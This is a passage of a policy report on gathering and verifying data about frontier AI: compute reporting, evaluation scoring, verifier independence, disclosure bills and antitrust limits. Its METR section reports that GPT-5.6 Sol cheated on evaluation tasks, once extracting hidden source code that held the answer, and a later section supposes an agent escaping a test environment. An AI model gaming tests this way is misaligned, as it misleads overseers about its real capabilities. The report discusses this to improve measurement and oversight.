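Cloud providers could also check who is renting the chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes rules like those that make banks verify their clients' identity. A provider would identify any customer above a compute threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. The UN board describes a stricter version, in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before a large training run, and the provider confirms the notification before supplying the chips.

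A customer could evade such rules by splitting its work among providers. If three providers each supplied 4 × 10^25 operations, each would see a customer below a threshold of 10^26, though the total would be 1.2 × 10^26. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to collaborate, and ask the government for guidance on how antitrust law applies. An independent holder could add up the three records without any provider seeing another's customer list. The scheme would still miss developers that own their clusters, unless the law treated them as their own providers. Egan and Heim leave that option open.

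### Choosing the scoring rules

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature, because companies do not make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI and nobody has settled how to measure it. Her objection is weak for compute, since a checker can confirm or refute a total once the law defines what to count. Test results fall between these two cases, because two honest testers can get very different scores from the same set of attempts.

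METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, is the clearest example. METR gives a model software tasks and works out its time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates:

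| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

The middle estimate is so uncertain because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that difference represents a year and a half of progress. A law that required extra safeguards above 50 hours would apply to Sol under two of the rules but not under METR's standard rule.

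METR considered none of the three robust. It relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other models. A holder that stored only the headline figure of 11.3 hours would have hidden this problem. It would also need the transcripts, the test conditions and the rule for detecting cheating, so that others could recalculate the figure. A verifier with access to the model could also rerun the tests.

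Research automation is even harder to score. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models did the rating. A model that tended to give AI too much credit would inflate the index. However, if the same model rated both months in the same way, the low February figure suggests that it was not crediting Claude with much human work then. The error could have grown since, as human and AI contributions became more mixed.

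An outside verifier could check the model's ratings at low cost by drawing 300 tasks at random, having experienced researchers rate them without seeing the model's ratings, and publishing how often the two sets of ratings agreed. It would also have to decide how to weight the tasks. If Claude leads 26 out of 100 tasks but those tasks use only 5% of the research compute, both figures are correct, but the second suggests much less automation.

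### Two databases in aviation

In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same fate a few weeks earlier, but United had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a national reporting programme. Pilots hesitated to report their errors to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, took over collecting the reports. The FAA still pays for most of the system.

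The Aviation Safety Reporting System holds voluntary reports of errors and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA's analysts remove the names and return the identifying part of the form to the sender. Anyone may search the anonymised database online. FAA rules forbid the agency to use a report against the person who filed it, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still put the violation on record, but it will normally waive the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the person reported it within ten days and the FAA had found no other violation by that person in the previous five years.

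The FAA began a different programme in 2007, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, operates it. Dozens of airlines contribute flight-recorder data from ordinary flights and safety reports from their employees, and MITRE combines these with radar, weather and other records. A board of government and industry representatives decides which studies to run. An airline can compare itself with the combined data but cannot look up a competitor. The FAA gets findings from the combined data but does not have free access to each airline's raw data. The programme's rules bar punitive use of the data. Separate FAA rules protect the flight-recorder data from use in enforcement, except for crimes and deliberate acts.

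NASA's system would suit near misses in AI. An engineer whose agent had escaped a test environment could report it without first persuading the company's lawyers. Immunity would have value only if a regulator had penalties to waive, so this kind of independent holder works better alongside a strong regulator than in place of one. Voluntary reports also cannot show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people saw it and did not report it.

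MITRE's programme is closer to what a database of compute and usage would need, but such a database would lack two of the programme's advantages. The programme pools data from so many airlines and flights that an average reveals little about any one company, whereas an average over five frontier developers can reveal a lot. Airlines also learn little about a rival's fares from flight data such as descent rates, while developers' chip counts and internal use bear directly on competition. The holder would therefore have to release fewer and older figures.

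Such a database would also attract thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used a substantial amount of its computing credits. In May, attackers systematically probed its public systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. An organisation that held five developers' training plans would probably face more determined attackers.

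### Money, access and staff

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Developers supply it with model access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Other verifiers have closer ties to developers. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Mowshowitz relays a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion before hiring it as an assessor. Goodfire reportedly declined, to its credit, but an assessor that its client might buy has an obvious reason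 to stay on good terms with that client.

A developer can influence a verifier as much by controlling its access as by paying it. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR said it had not changed its conclusions as a result. But it warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

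METR's record suggests that it does not agree with Anthropic simply because Anthropic gives it access. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic kept working with METR after the first review. Another developer, or Anthropic under more pressure, might choose a more agreeable verifier.

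Staff also move between developers and verifiers. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had worked at OpenAI. In 2025 three researchers left Epoch AI to start Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI agents. Few people understand frontier training well enough to check it, and most of them learned it at a developer, so a ban on hiring from the industry would leave verifiers short of expertise. Moves from verifiers to developers are more worrying, because an evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer may go easy on it. Requiring evaluators to wait a year before taking such a job would reduce that temptation, though verifiers might have to pay more to recruit.

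### The FrontierMath dispute

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI launched in November 2024 to test AI models. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch did not acknowledge this until OpenAI announced on 20 December that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved about 2%. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems complained that nobody had told them.

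Epoch's contract with OpenAI prevented it from disclosing their partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement. In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director and later a co-founder of Mechanize, admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was withholding a separate set from OpenAI as a check. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 that April, the model solved about 10%. Epoch gave innocent explanations for the difference from OpenAI's result: the released model was not the one OpenAI had tested, OpenAI may have used more computing power, and the set of problems had changed.

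None of this shows that OpenAI cheated, but Epoch had accepted terms that stopped outsiders from judging for themselves. That secrecy did more damage than OpenAI's funding. Test problems that the paying developer never sees are the best protection, because they work even if nobody trusts the developer's promises. Compute figures have no equivalent of a secret test set, so an independent holder of those figures would have to rely more on its funding rules and its right to publish.

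### Proposals for keeping verifiers independent

The most direct remedy is to stop developers from choosing their own verifiers. A government could assign the verifiers and pay them from a fund to which every developer contributes. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this approach in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers assigned some auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

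The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment. Measuring smoke is also more routine than judging an AI model, and Gujarat had many auditors to choose from. Only a few organisations can assess a frontier developer, so random assignment would often select the same ones. Central payment and repeat checks would be easier to adopt than random assignment. For example, a second organisation could recheck a sample of the transcripts behind each important score.

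Accreditation would let the government set minimum standards of competence and independence while still letting developers choose among approved verifiers. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills in Congress would rely on verifiers of this general kind.

SB 813, one of two measures that make up California's approach, concerns private organisations that would verify AI models with the state's approval. The version Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 would have had the attorney general designate these organisations, with the power to revoke the designation of any that lost its independence from the industry. It would also have given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits over injury and damage. Developers would therefore have had strong reasons both to seek certification and to look for the most lenient certifier.

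AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, provides for a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct to the state. A register makes it easier to trace a bad auditor, but enrolment does not prove that an auditor has the technical skill to do the work, such as reading a training log.

Neither registration nor approval gives a verifier the right to enter a developer's offices. METR already operates without fees, so a new payment system would change little for it. It would gain more from a law that required developers to answer its data requests and gave someone other than the developer the power to rule on disputed redactions.

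## The case for collecting less, or for publishing instead

Some opponents of confidential filing with government think the burdens of compulsory collection outweigh its benefits, and want officials to collect less or nothing. Others want the figures published so that researchers, investors and customers can use them too.

### What critics of the 2024 rule asked for

The case for collecting less appears most fully in the comments on the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for quarterly reports on large training runs and computing clusters. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, urged the department to withdraw the rule, arguing that the reports would add red tape, deter innovation and put proprietary information at risk.

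The main business groups asked only for lighter reporting requirements. SIIA (2024), which represents nearly 400 software and information companies, and CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and internet companies, wanted reports once or twice a year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024), wanted them once a year. All three thought Commerce's estimate of about 330 hours a year per company was too low. The Chamber pointed out that a report would need people from computing infrastructure, model development, testing, business forecasting and legal teams.

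They may well be right about the hours, but the cost would still be small. Even if the true figure were ten times as high, each company would need fewer than two full-time employees. At an assumed $300 an hour, they would cost $1 million a year, while renting the chips for the imaginary run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would cost about $430 million. SIIA also worried about start-ups, but few can pay for a run of 10^26 operations, which costs about $140 million at the same rental price.

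The critics have a better case on scope. Commerce could have asked about much more than the topics it listed. SIIA warned that too much data might make the reports less useful to officials, and wanted Commerce to collect only what national defence required. Each extra answer is also one more secret that someone could steal. An office that only needs to know which companies have crossed a threshold can ask for a yes or no, and has no reason to store parameter counts and start dates.

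Several of the other complaints have simple remedies. CCIA suggested that a company with nothing new to report about a cluster should only have to confirm that the cluster is still running. Both associations objected to sending such material by email. They also wanted a consistent way to count compute and recommended the Frontier Model Forum's principles. Officials could save time by using those principles as a first draft, but they were written by the companies whose compute would be counted.

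The companies most likely to have to report raised the fewest objections. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) found that no leading developer that commented opposed compulsory reporting in principle. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year, more time to answer and secure handling. OpenAI wanted standardised questions and a limit on how the government could use the answers. Some commenters wanted a wider system, including the think tank IAPS, whose *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended a voluntary channel for individual employees and third parties.

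### The legal basis and foreign developers

Americans for Prosperity Foundation objected mainly on legal grounds. It argued that Commerce was relying on the Defense Production Act, which the group regards as an emergency law, when AI was not an emergency. The government had mostly used the act's survey power for one-off studies of particular industries, including one of the AI industry in 1994. The 2024 rule would have used that power to collect reports indefinitely.

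Bullock replies that nothing in the act rules out a continuing survey, and that the act's definition of national defence has long covered matters such as energy and critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties have used the act for purposes far from weapons production, such as supplying California with natural gas in the energy crisis of 2000–2001. He thinks critics can reasonably call the rule bad policy but would struggle to show it was unlawful. No court decided whether it was lawful, because Commerce dropped the rule.

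Congress could resolve the legal objection by passing a statute. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the reports but still urged Congress to authorise them explicitly. The objection therefore applies to one way of imposing the duty, and not to the reporting bills now in Congress.

A federal rule would also have left out foreign developers. The duty applied to "covered U.S. persons", according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*, so DeepSeek in China would have filed nothing. This matters little to an office that wants to know what American industry can supply to the armed forces, but it would leave a gap in the data of one that wants to know how fast the world's frontier is moving. An American company might also resent filing reports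 that its Chinese competitors do not, but leaving American companies out as well would make the gap larger.

### Open-source projects

The Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation think tank, objected in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* that the questions suited open-source projects poorly. It said that when many people have built a model together, sometimes across borders, it is often unclear who owns or possesses the weights. Contributors working informally could hardly vouch for the model's security.

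This describes many small projects, but not the largest open models so far. Someone paid for the chips, and a company such as Meta or DeepSeek released the model under its own name. That company can report its training run like any other developer. The questions about weights do stop making sense after release, because anyone can then have a copy and there is nothing left to guard. Commerce could have let open developers skip those questions from then on. The objection would be stronger if volunteers learned to train a frontier model together on scattered machines, since no single participant might then know the total compute.

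### Compute as a measure of danger

The Center for Data Innovation argued mainly that compute is a "poor measure" of risk, because a model trained with a great deal of compute may be harmless and a better-designed one may be dangerous with much less. It preferred thresholds based on performance, in line with draft guidelines that the government's own AI Safety Institute had published that July. It agreed that data on the industry would help the government understand America's capabilities and vulnerabilities, and did not oppose collection as such.

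Developers can make a model more capable without raising its reported training compute in at least three ways. One is to find a better training method. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. An ability that takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^26 in a year, which is the American threshold, and about 3 × 10^25 in two years. The compute needed would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 soon after the third year.

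Another is distillation. Suppose the model from the imaginary run, with 10^12 active parameters, writes 5 × 10^12 tokens of answers, and a student model with 10^11 parameters learns from them:

Training the student: 6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12 = 3 × 10^24 FLOP

Writing the answers: 2 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^12 = 10^25 FLOP

The student model may gain much of the larger model's ability with 1% of the compute used to train the larger model. If the developer must also count the compute used to generate the answers, as the EU requires for synthetic data, the total is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU's threshold but far below the American one. A developer that bought the answers from a competitor might not know how much compute they took, because it would not know the size of the competitor's model.

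Finally, a developer can use more compute when running the model, which leaves the training total unchanged at 3 × 10^26 operations. At two operations per parameter per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens from the larger model takes 2 × 10^15 operations. If the model reasons through a million tokens first, it takes about 2 × 10^18, a thousand times as many, and it may solve problems it got wrong in the short answer.

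*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* accepts that compute does not track every risk and that better algorithms could reduce the amount needed, but argues that a threshold should be "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", with a mechanism for updating it. Compute suits this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training and an outsider can check it afterwards, whereas performance cannot be tested until the model exists. A performance threshold would also depend on scoring rules, and the choice of rules changed the result of METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of about 24.

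This reply addresses only the harmless models that a filter catches, which officials can test and clear. Nobody looks further at a dangerous model that the filter misses, and all three of these methods produce misses. This is less of a problem with the leading developers, which will use better methods on top of enormous training runs and so stay above any likely threshold. The misses will mostly be models from followers that reach last year's dangerous abilities with less compute. Regulators could lower the threshold, but would then have more harmless models to examine. They could also keep a power to designate models below it, as the EU has done.

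The objection is also about using compute to decide who must report, which doesn't settle whether compute is worth reporting. Even someone who thinks compute is a bad guide to danger has a reason to want it on record, because officials would need compute figures alongside test scores to see how fast training methods were improving, and therefore when their threshold had become too high.

### Thresholds based on the company

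Lawmakers can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing which companies to cover instead of which models. Dean Ball (2025), a former White House adviser on AI, proposes in his draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, that any developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the past 36 months should publish a safety framework. California's SB 53, ARI's blueprint and Anthropic's draft bill also use revenue or spending, in some cases together with compute.

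A spending threshold covers everything a large developer does. If a company has spent $1.2 billion, its distilled models, reasoning models and internal models can all fall under the same duty, however little compute each one took. Ball would start the compliance period for newly covered companies when the spending appears in their audited accounts, so an independent auditor will already have checked it.

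Spending thresholds based on company accounts have problems too. Ball counts spending "predominantly attributable" to frontier research and leaves out general overhead, so two companies with similar laboratories could cross the threshold at different times. Audited accounts also appear months after the money is spent. Spending and compute thresholds can both miss followers, such as a small company that distils a dangerous model for $20 million.

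Ball's other trigger, an average of 25 million monthly users in the United States over the preceding 12 months, is even slower. A product that grew steadily from nothing to 50 million users in a year would reach that average only in the twelfth month. That delay may be acceptable for a rule about how chatbots treat children, which is Ball's main use for the trigger, but it is far too long for dangerous capabilities.

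A spending threshold looks better than a compute threshold alone for deciding who must file regular reports, because the same few companies do most of the frontier work and their accounts are easy to check. A compute threshold is still useful as a second trigger, to catch a newcomer that rents a huge cluster before it has much of a financial record.

### Bills for public disclosure

The bill that comes closest to making the data public is the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, which Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 26 March. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, to write disclosure rules within a year. Developers would publish information on their websites, and the FTC would gather it in one place in a machine-readable format.

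A developer would come under the rules if it met any one of four conditions: training compute above 10^26 operations including fine-tuning, more than 10 million monthly users, more than 10 million monthly downloads, or high performance at tasks that could pose significant risks. Adding conditions other than compute is sensible because compute is a weak filter, and a distilled model that becomes popular would still qualify. The performance condition might cover an unpopular distilled model, but it is vague, and a developer that had not tested its model could say that it did not know whether the condition applied.

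The rules would have to cover the computing power used "to train and operate" a model, its results on standard benchmarks, and how it handles subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. Including operation matters because it would reveal some of the compute used for reasoning. But the FTC would decide which items went to the public and which went only to the agency. A range might satisfy the compute requirement, because the bill does not ask for an exact total.

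The sponsors mainly have consumers in mind. FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models* quotes Beyer on biased models that lead to rejected loan applications or faulty medical decisions. Details of training data might help these consumers, but a compute total would not. Researchers and forecasters are the ones who need compute figures, so the FTC would have little reason to insist on precision if it judged the rules only by their value to consumers.

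The Senate's newer measure has less to do with the data at issue. Democrats Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republicans Katie Britt and James Lankford announced it on 24 September (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). According to WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency*, it would require companies to disclose what data their models collect, how they protect children and adults, and how they prevent misuse and dangerous operation. The FTC would enforce these duties, none of which requires companies to publish compute, test scores or the number of users.

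Ball's draft would have developers publish rules of conduct instead of measurements. Each developer's safety framework would have to state which capabilities the company considers dangerous, how it tests for them and when it would stop training or deployment. Developers with enough users would also publish a specification of how their models should behave. Ball thinks the courts, applying ordinary duties of care, are better suited to AI than detailed regulation. A published promise helps courts because an injured person can compare what the company did with what it said it would do. But outsiders who read that a company will stop at level 3 still would not know whether its model had reached level 2.

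| | House bill | Senate bill | Ball's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, with the FTC deciding how much is public | Not among the listed disclosures | No |
| Capability results | Results on standard benchmarks | Not among the listed disclosures | Test methods and danger thresholds, but no duty to publish scores |
| Usage figures | Only to decide who is covered | Not among the listed disclosures | Only to decide who is covered |
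| Open models | Exempt if "fully open-source" | Covered | Covered |
| Enforcement | FTC | FTC | FTC |

The House bill does not define "fully open-source". Ball's draft reserves the term for models released with their code and training data, and uses "open-weights" for models released with only their parameters. If the FTC read the exemption that narrowly, most well-known downloadable models would have to comply.

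Industry has its own reason to support disclosure. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* reports that companies want a single federal rule in place of several state ones. Ball's draft would partly do this by barring states from imposing certain new duties on developers, including disclosure duties, for three years. So a weak federal transparency law could leave the public with less information than it would otherwise have.

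### What publication changes

Publishing data removes the power that comes from holding it in secret. No official can leak a public figure, show it to a favoured company or quietly put it to a new use. Publication also lets more people check the data. Epoch AI could compare a published compute total with its estimates of a company's data centres. An engineer who worked on the training run would notice a false published figure, but would probably never see one in a confidential filing. If the developer sells shares, its investors could sue over a false figure that mattered to the share price.

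Someone still has to punish false statements, and an FTC lawyer who doubted a published total would need the job logs or the cloud provider's bill, both of which are confidential. With publication, the government would therefore need access to private records less often, but it would still need it sometimes. In a letter to Senate leaders in September 2026, ARI (2026) and a group of other organisations argued that transparency will fall short without binding federal standards and compulsory independent audits. ARI has also endorsed the House bill, according to *Beyer, Lawler, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (Beyer). ARI proposed confidential quarterly filings as well, so it evidently sees no conflict between publishing some data and filing the rest.

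The main drawback of publishing is that every rival sees the figures, including rivals abroad that publish nothing. Because there are so few frontier developers, publishing figures regularly could also make it easier for them to coordinate. It helps the public to know that a model's safeguards against biological misuse failed in 3% of attempts, but publishing the prompts that worked would mainly help attackers.

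The House bill allows redactions to protect security and public safety but does not list trade secrets as a separate ground, so a developer could not redact a figure merely because a competitor would want it. However, the bill also lets companies redact what they send to the FTC if they include a brief justification, so the agency might be unable to judge whether a redaction was fair. Ball's draft allows redactions for trade secrets but requires the company to keep an unredacted copy for five years, which an investigator could request.

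Publication may also lead companies to measure less. Suppose a developer is considering ten optional risk tests and expects two to go badly. If it must publish every result, it can avoid embarrassment by running only the other eight. Neither the public nor the developer would then learn about the two problems. Confidential filing creates the same incentive, but a weaker one. A law could name the tests that every developer must run, but SIIA warned that benchmarks go out of date and that companies may game them. The problem hardly arises for compute, because a developer cannot run a cluster without tracking what its chips are doing.

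### What could be published at little cost

Publishing capability results for models already on sale would harm developers least, because rivals can test those models themselves. Most developers already publish their scores, so a law would add most by requiring them to publish the test conditions and scoring rules. Developers could withhold the dangerous details of weapons and cyber tests, and any test questions that future models might train on. Results for unreleased models are too useful to rivals to publish.

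Each developer could publish one rounded total for training compute a year after releasing a model. A figure of 3 × 10^26 would mean between 2.5 and 3.5 × 10^26, which is much more precise than Epoch AI's estimates from test scores. Researchers could follow growth again. A rival would learn roughly how much compute went into a model that its developer had probably replaced. The developer would not have to reveal its chip count, its parameters or anything about a run in progress. Officials who want to act before a release would still need earlier notice.

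Deployment figures are the hardest to publish. A rounded count of users does little harm, and companies often announce one when it makes them look good, but monthly figures by type of customer would show rivals which markets to target. The government can get some of this information from customers instead. A House discussion draft of June 2026 would have the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics add questions on AI use to their surveys, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The published results could show how many businesses use AI, and in which industries, without exposing any developer's sales. They would reveal almost nothing about internal deployment, in which developers use their own models.

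## When rivals may lawfully see each other's data

Developers that share data with each other take a legal risk they would avoid by filing it with a government instead. Competition law in the United States and the European Union can forbid rivals from exchanging information even if they never discuss prices. The main US provision, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include agreements to share data.

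### How shared data can slow a market

Suppose developer A can finish a model in March by spending an extra $600 million, or in September at the normal cost. A thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival, B, will launch in March. If B does and A has nothing new to sell, A will lose $2 billion in sales. The expected loss from waiting is therefore $1 billion, so A spends the $600 million. But if B shows A its release calendar, with a launch planned for September, A saves its money and launches in September too. Customers then wait six more months for a better model, even though the companies agreed only to share calendars.

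If the calendar had shown a March launch, A would have rushed, as it already planned to. With these numbers, the information can only slow A down, but it could make a complacent company speed up. If A had put the chance of a March launch at 20%, the expected cost of waiting would have been only $400 million, and news of a March launch would have made it hurry. An exchange can therefore also sharpen competition, but companies already in a race mostly learn from it when they can slow down.

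A developer orders chips long before it uses them, partly for fear that a rival will have more. If it learns from the rival's compute plans that the rival has ordered few, it can order fewer itself, and both can keep prices up because neither has the spare capacity to take on the other's customers. A developer that sees a rival's test results for unreleased models can judge whether to hold back its own finished model or skip a price cut.

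People who want AI development to slow down might welcome some of this. But the monthly reports that would help two developers keep a safety agreement would also help them maintain a cartel, and customers could not easily tell which arrangement they were paying for.

### What American courts have allowed

American courts judge agreements between competitors by one of two tests. Price fixing and bare limits on output are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without examining their effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

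In *American Column & Lumber* (1921), the Supreme Court ruled against an association of hardwood producers. About 365 companies, which produced about a third of the country's hardwood, sent the association daily copies of their orders and monthly reports on production and stock. The association sent back lists of individual sales and each member's production, and its manager of statistics urged members not to produce too much. The members had no written agreement on price or output, but the Court inferred a conspiracy from the reports, the meetings and the steep rise in prices.

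Four years later, in *Maple Flooring*, the Court allowed a more limited exchange. Twenty-two makers of wooden flooring circulated average costs and summaries of past sales and stocks through their trade association. The summaries did not identify individual companies, and customers could read them in trade journals. The association also sent them to the Commerce Department.

*Container Corporation* (1969) shows that companies can break the law by sharing much less data. Makers of cardboard boxes in the Southeast gave one another, on request, the latest price they had charged or quoted to a particular customer, and expected the same in return. They had not agreed to stick to those prices, but the Court still found a violation because a few sellers dominated the market, the boxes were interchangeable and the exchange tended to keep prices close together.

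The Court was less strict in *United States v. Gypsum* (1978), a criminal case about plasterboard makers who telephoned rivals to check their prices. It said that exchanging information does not always harm competition and can make a market more efficient, so judges should consider the structure of the industry and the kind of information exchanged.

In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court set out factors for judging whether rivals may lawfully share data. Fourteen oil companies had pooled data on what they paid professional staff, and an employee claimed this held salaries down. The court let her suit proceed without deciding whether the companies had broken the law. It considered how recent and specific the data were, whether the public could see them, whether the companies met to discuss them, and whether firms in that market could coordinate.

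A public table of past training totals would look fairly safe by these standards. A monthly list of each developer's chip orders and release dates, circulated only among developers, would look much like the hardwood reports. The market itself is harder to judge, because there are few frontier developers, which makes coordination easier, but their models differ and improve quickly, unlike cardboard boxes. Developers would therefore struggle to settle on a common price, though they would find it easier to agree to postpone launches.

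### The Agri Stats case

Giving its data to a third party may not spare a developer these problems. Agri Stats, an Indiana consultancy, was a third party that took figures on prices, costs and output from meat processors' accounting systems and sold them back to the processors in detailed reports. Its clients accounted for more than 90% of American sales of broiler chickens, according to Economic Liberties, a group that campaigns against monopolies. Restaurants and grocers could not get the reports.

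The Justice Department sued Agri Stats in September 2023, and six states joined the case. WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement In Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026) notes that enforcers often use an information exchange as evidence of a hidden price-fixing agreement, but that this was a rare case attacking the harm done by the exchange itself. Agri Stats argued that the government plaintiffs had no empirical evidence of higher prices or lower output across the market, but the judge refused to decide the case without a trial.

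The parties settled in May 2026, shortly before the trial was due to start, and Agri Stats admitted nothing. Mondaq's *DOJ Proposes Antitrust Settlement With Data Consultant* sets out the proposed terms, which needed a court's approval:

- Agri Stats may report sales data only in aggregated or statistical form, and may not report production, costs or labour for a single company or plant.
- Data must be at least 45 days old on average, and data that reflect production decisions at least 90 days old.
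- Any interested American buyer, including restaurants and grocers, may purchase the reports on reasonable terms.
- A court-appointed monitor will supervise the company for seven years.

In its statement to the court, the department worried that processors could use the reports to "effectively monitor output decisions by their competitors" (quoted in MLex's *US DOJ submits competitive impact statement for Agri Stats settlement*, 2026). Developers that had agreed to limit their training compute would need to monitor each other in the same way. But a settlement binds only the parties, and no court ruled on the merits, so another judge could see such an exchange differently.

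The age limits would also work badly for frontier AI. A broiler chicken is ready for slaughter in about seven weeks, so 90-day-old production data describe birds that processors have already sold. If a developer reported the start of a 90-day training run after the same delay, its rivals would learn of it on the day the run ended, probably before the model went on sale. A safe delay for AI data would have to start at the model's release.

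The department also thinks that aggregated or anonymised data can raise antitrust concerns if they are detailed, recent or easy to trace to a company, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Settlement With Agri Stats And Recent Speech Signal Heightened Scrutiny*. An independent institute that held compute figures would therefore face little legal risk from collecting them, and most of its risk would come from the data it sent back to companies.

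### A safety zone that frontier developers would fail

Until 2023, companies had a rough test for what they could safely exchange. In guidance for the health care industry in the 1990s, the Justice Department and the FTC had described a "safety zone" of exchanges they would not normally challenge. Arnold & Porter's *Crying Fowl* (2026) reports that companies often applied the guidance in other industries.

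Five hypothetical developers hold 35%, 25%, 20%, 12% and 8% of their combined training compute, and they want an independent institute to tell them the total.

| Condition for the safety zone | The developers' exchange | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A third party manages it | The institute collects the figures | Yes |
| The data are more than three months old | The institute waits six months | Yes |
| At least five companies contribute to each statistic | Exactly five | Yes |
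| No company accounts for more than 25% of a statistic | The largest accounts for 35% | No |

The guidance also required data to be aggregated enough that recipients could not identify any one company's figures. Leaving out the largest developer would not help, because only four would remain and the next largest would have 38% of the total. Adding developers would work only if they were big, because bringing the leader down to 25% would take extra compute equal to 40% of the current total, or two newcomers the size of the third-largest developer. Averaging percentages might be easier. If each developer reported the share of its research compute that AI agents use, and the institute weighted all five equally, each would account for 20% of the average. That would arguably pass, though five companies can still learn a lot about one another from an average.

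An exchange outside the zone could still be legal, but it lacked the agencies' reassurance. No exchange has had that reassurance since the two agencies withdrew the guidance in 2023. In December 2024 they also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had offered a safe harbour to companies with a combined market share of up to 20%.

The agencies asked for comments on replacement guidelines in 2026. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) wants the agencies to restore the 20% safe-harbour limit and set a 25% limit for joint research. If the percentages in the example were market shares, only the two smallest developers could use either safe harbour, and only with each other, so general guidelines would do little to help the leading developers.

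### The European rule

The European Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines explain how it applies Article 101 of the EU treaty to cooperation between competitors. They treat exchanging some kinds of information as a restriction of competition "by object", meaning the Commission need not prove any effect on the market. Such information includes pricing intentions, current and future production capacity, and future product features that matter to consumers. Chip orders and the abilities of unreleased models would fit these descriptions well.

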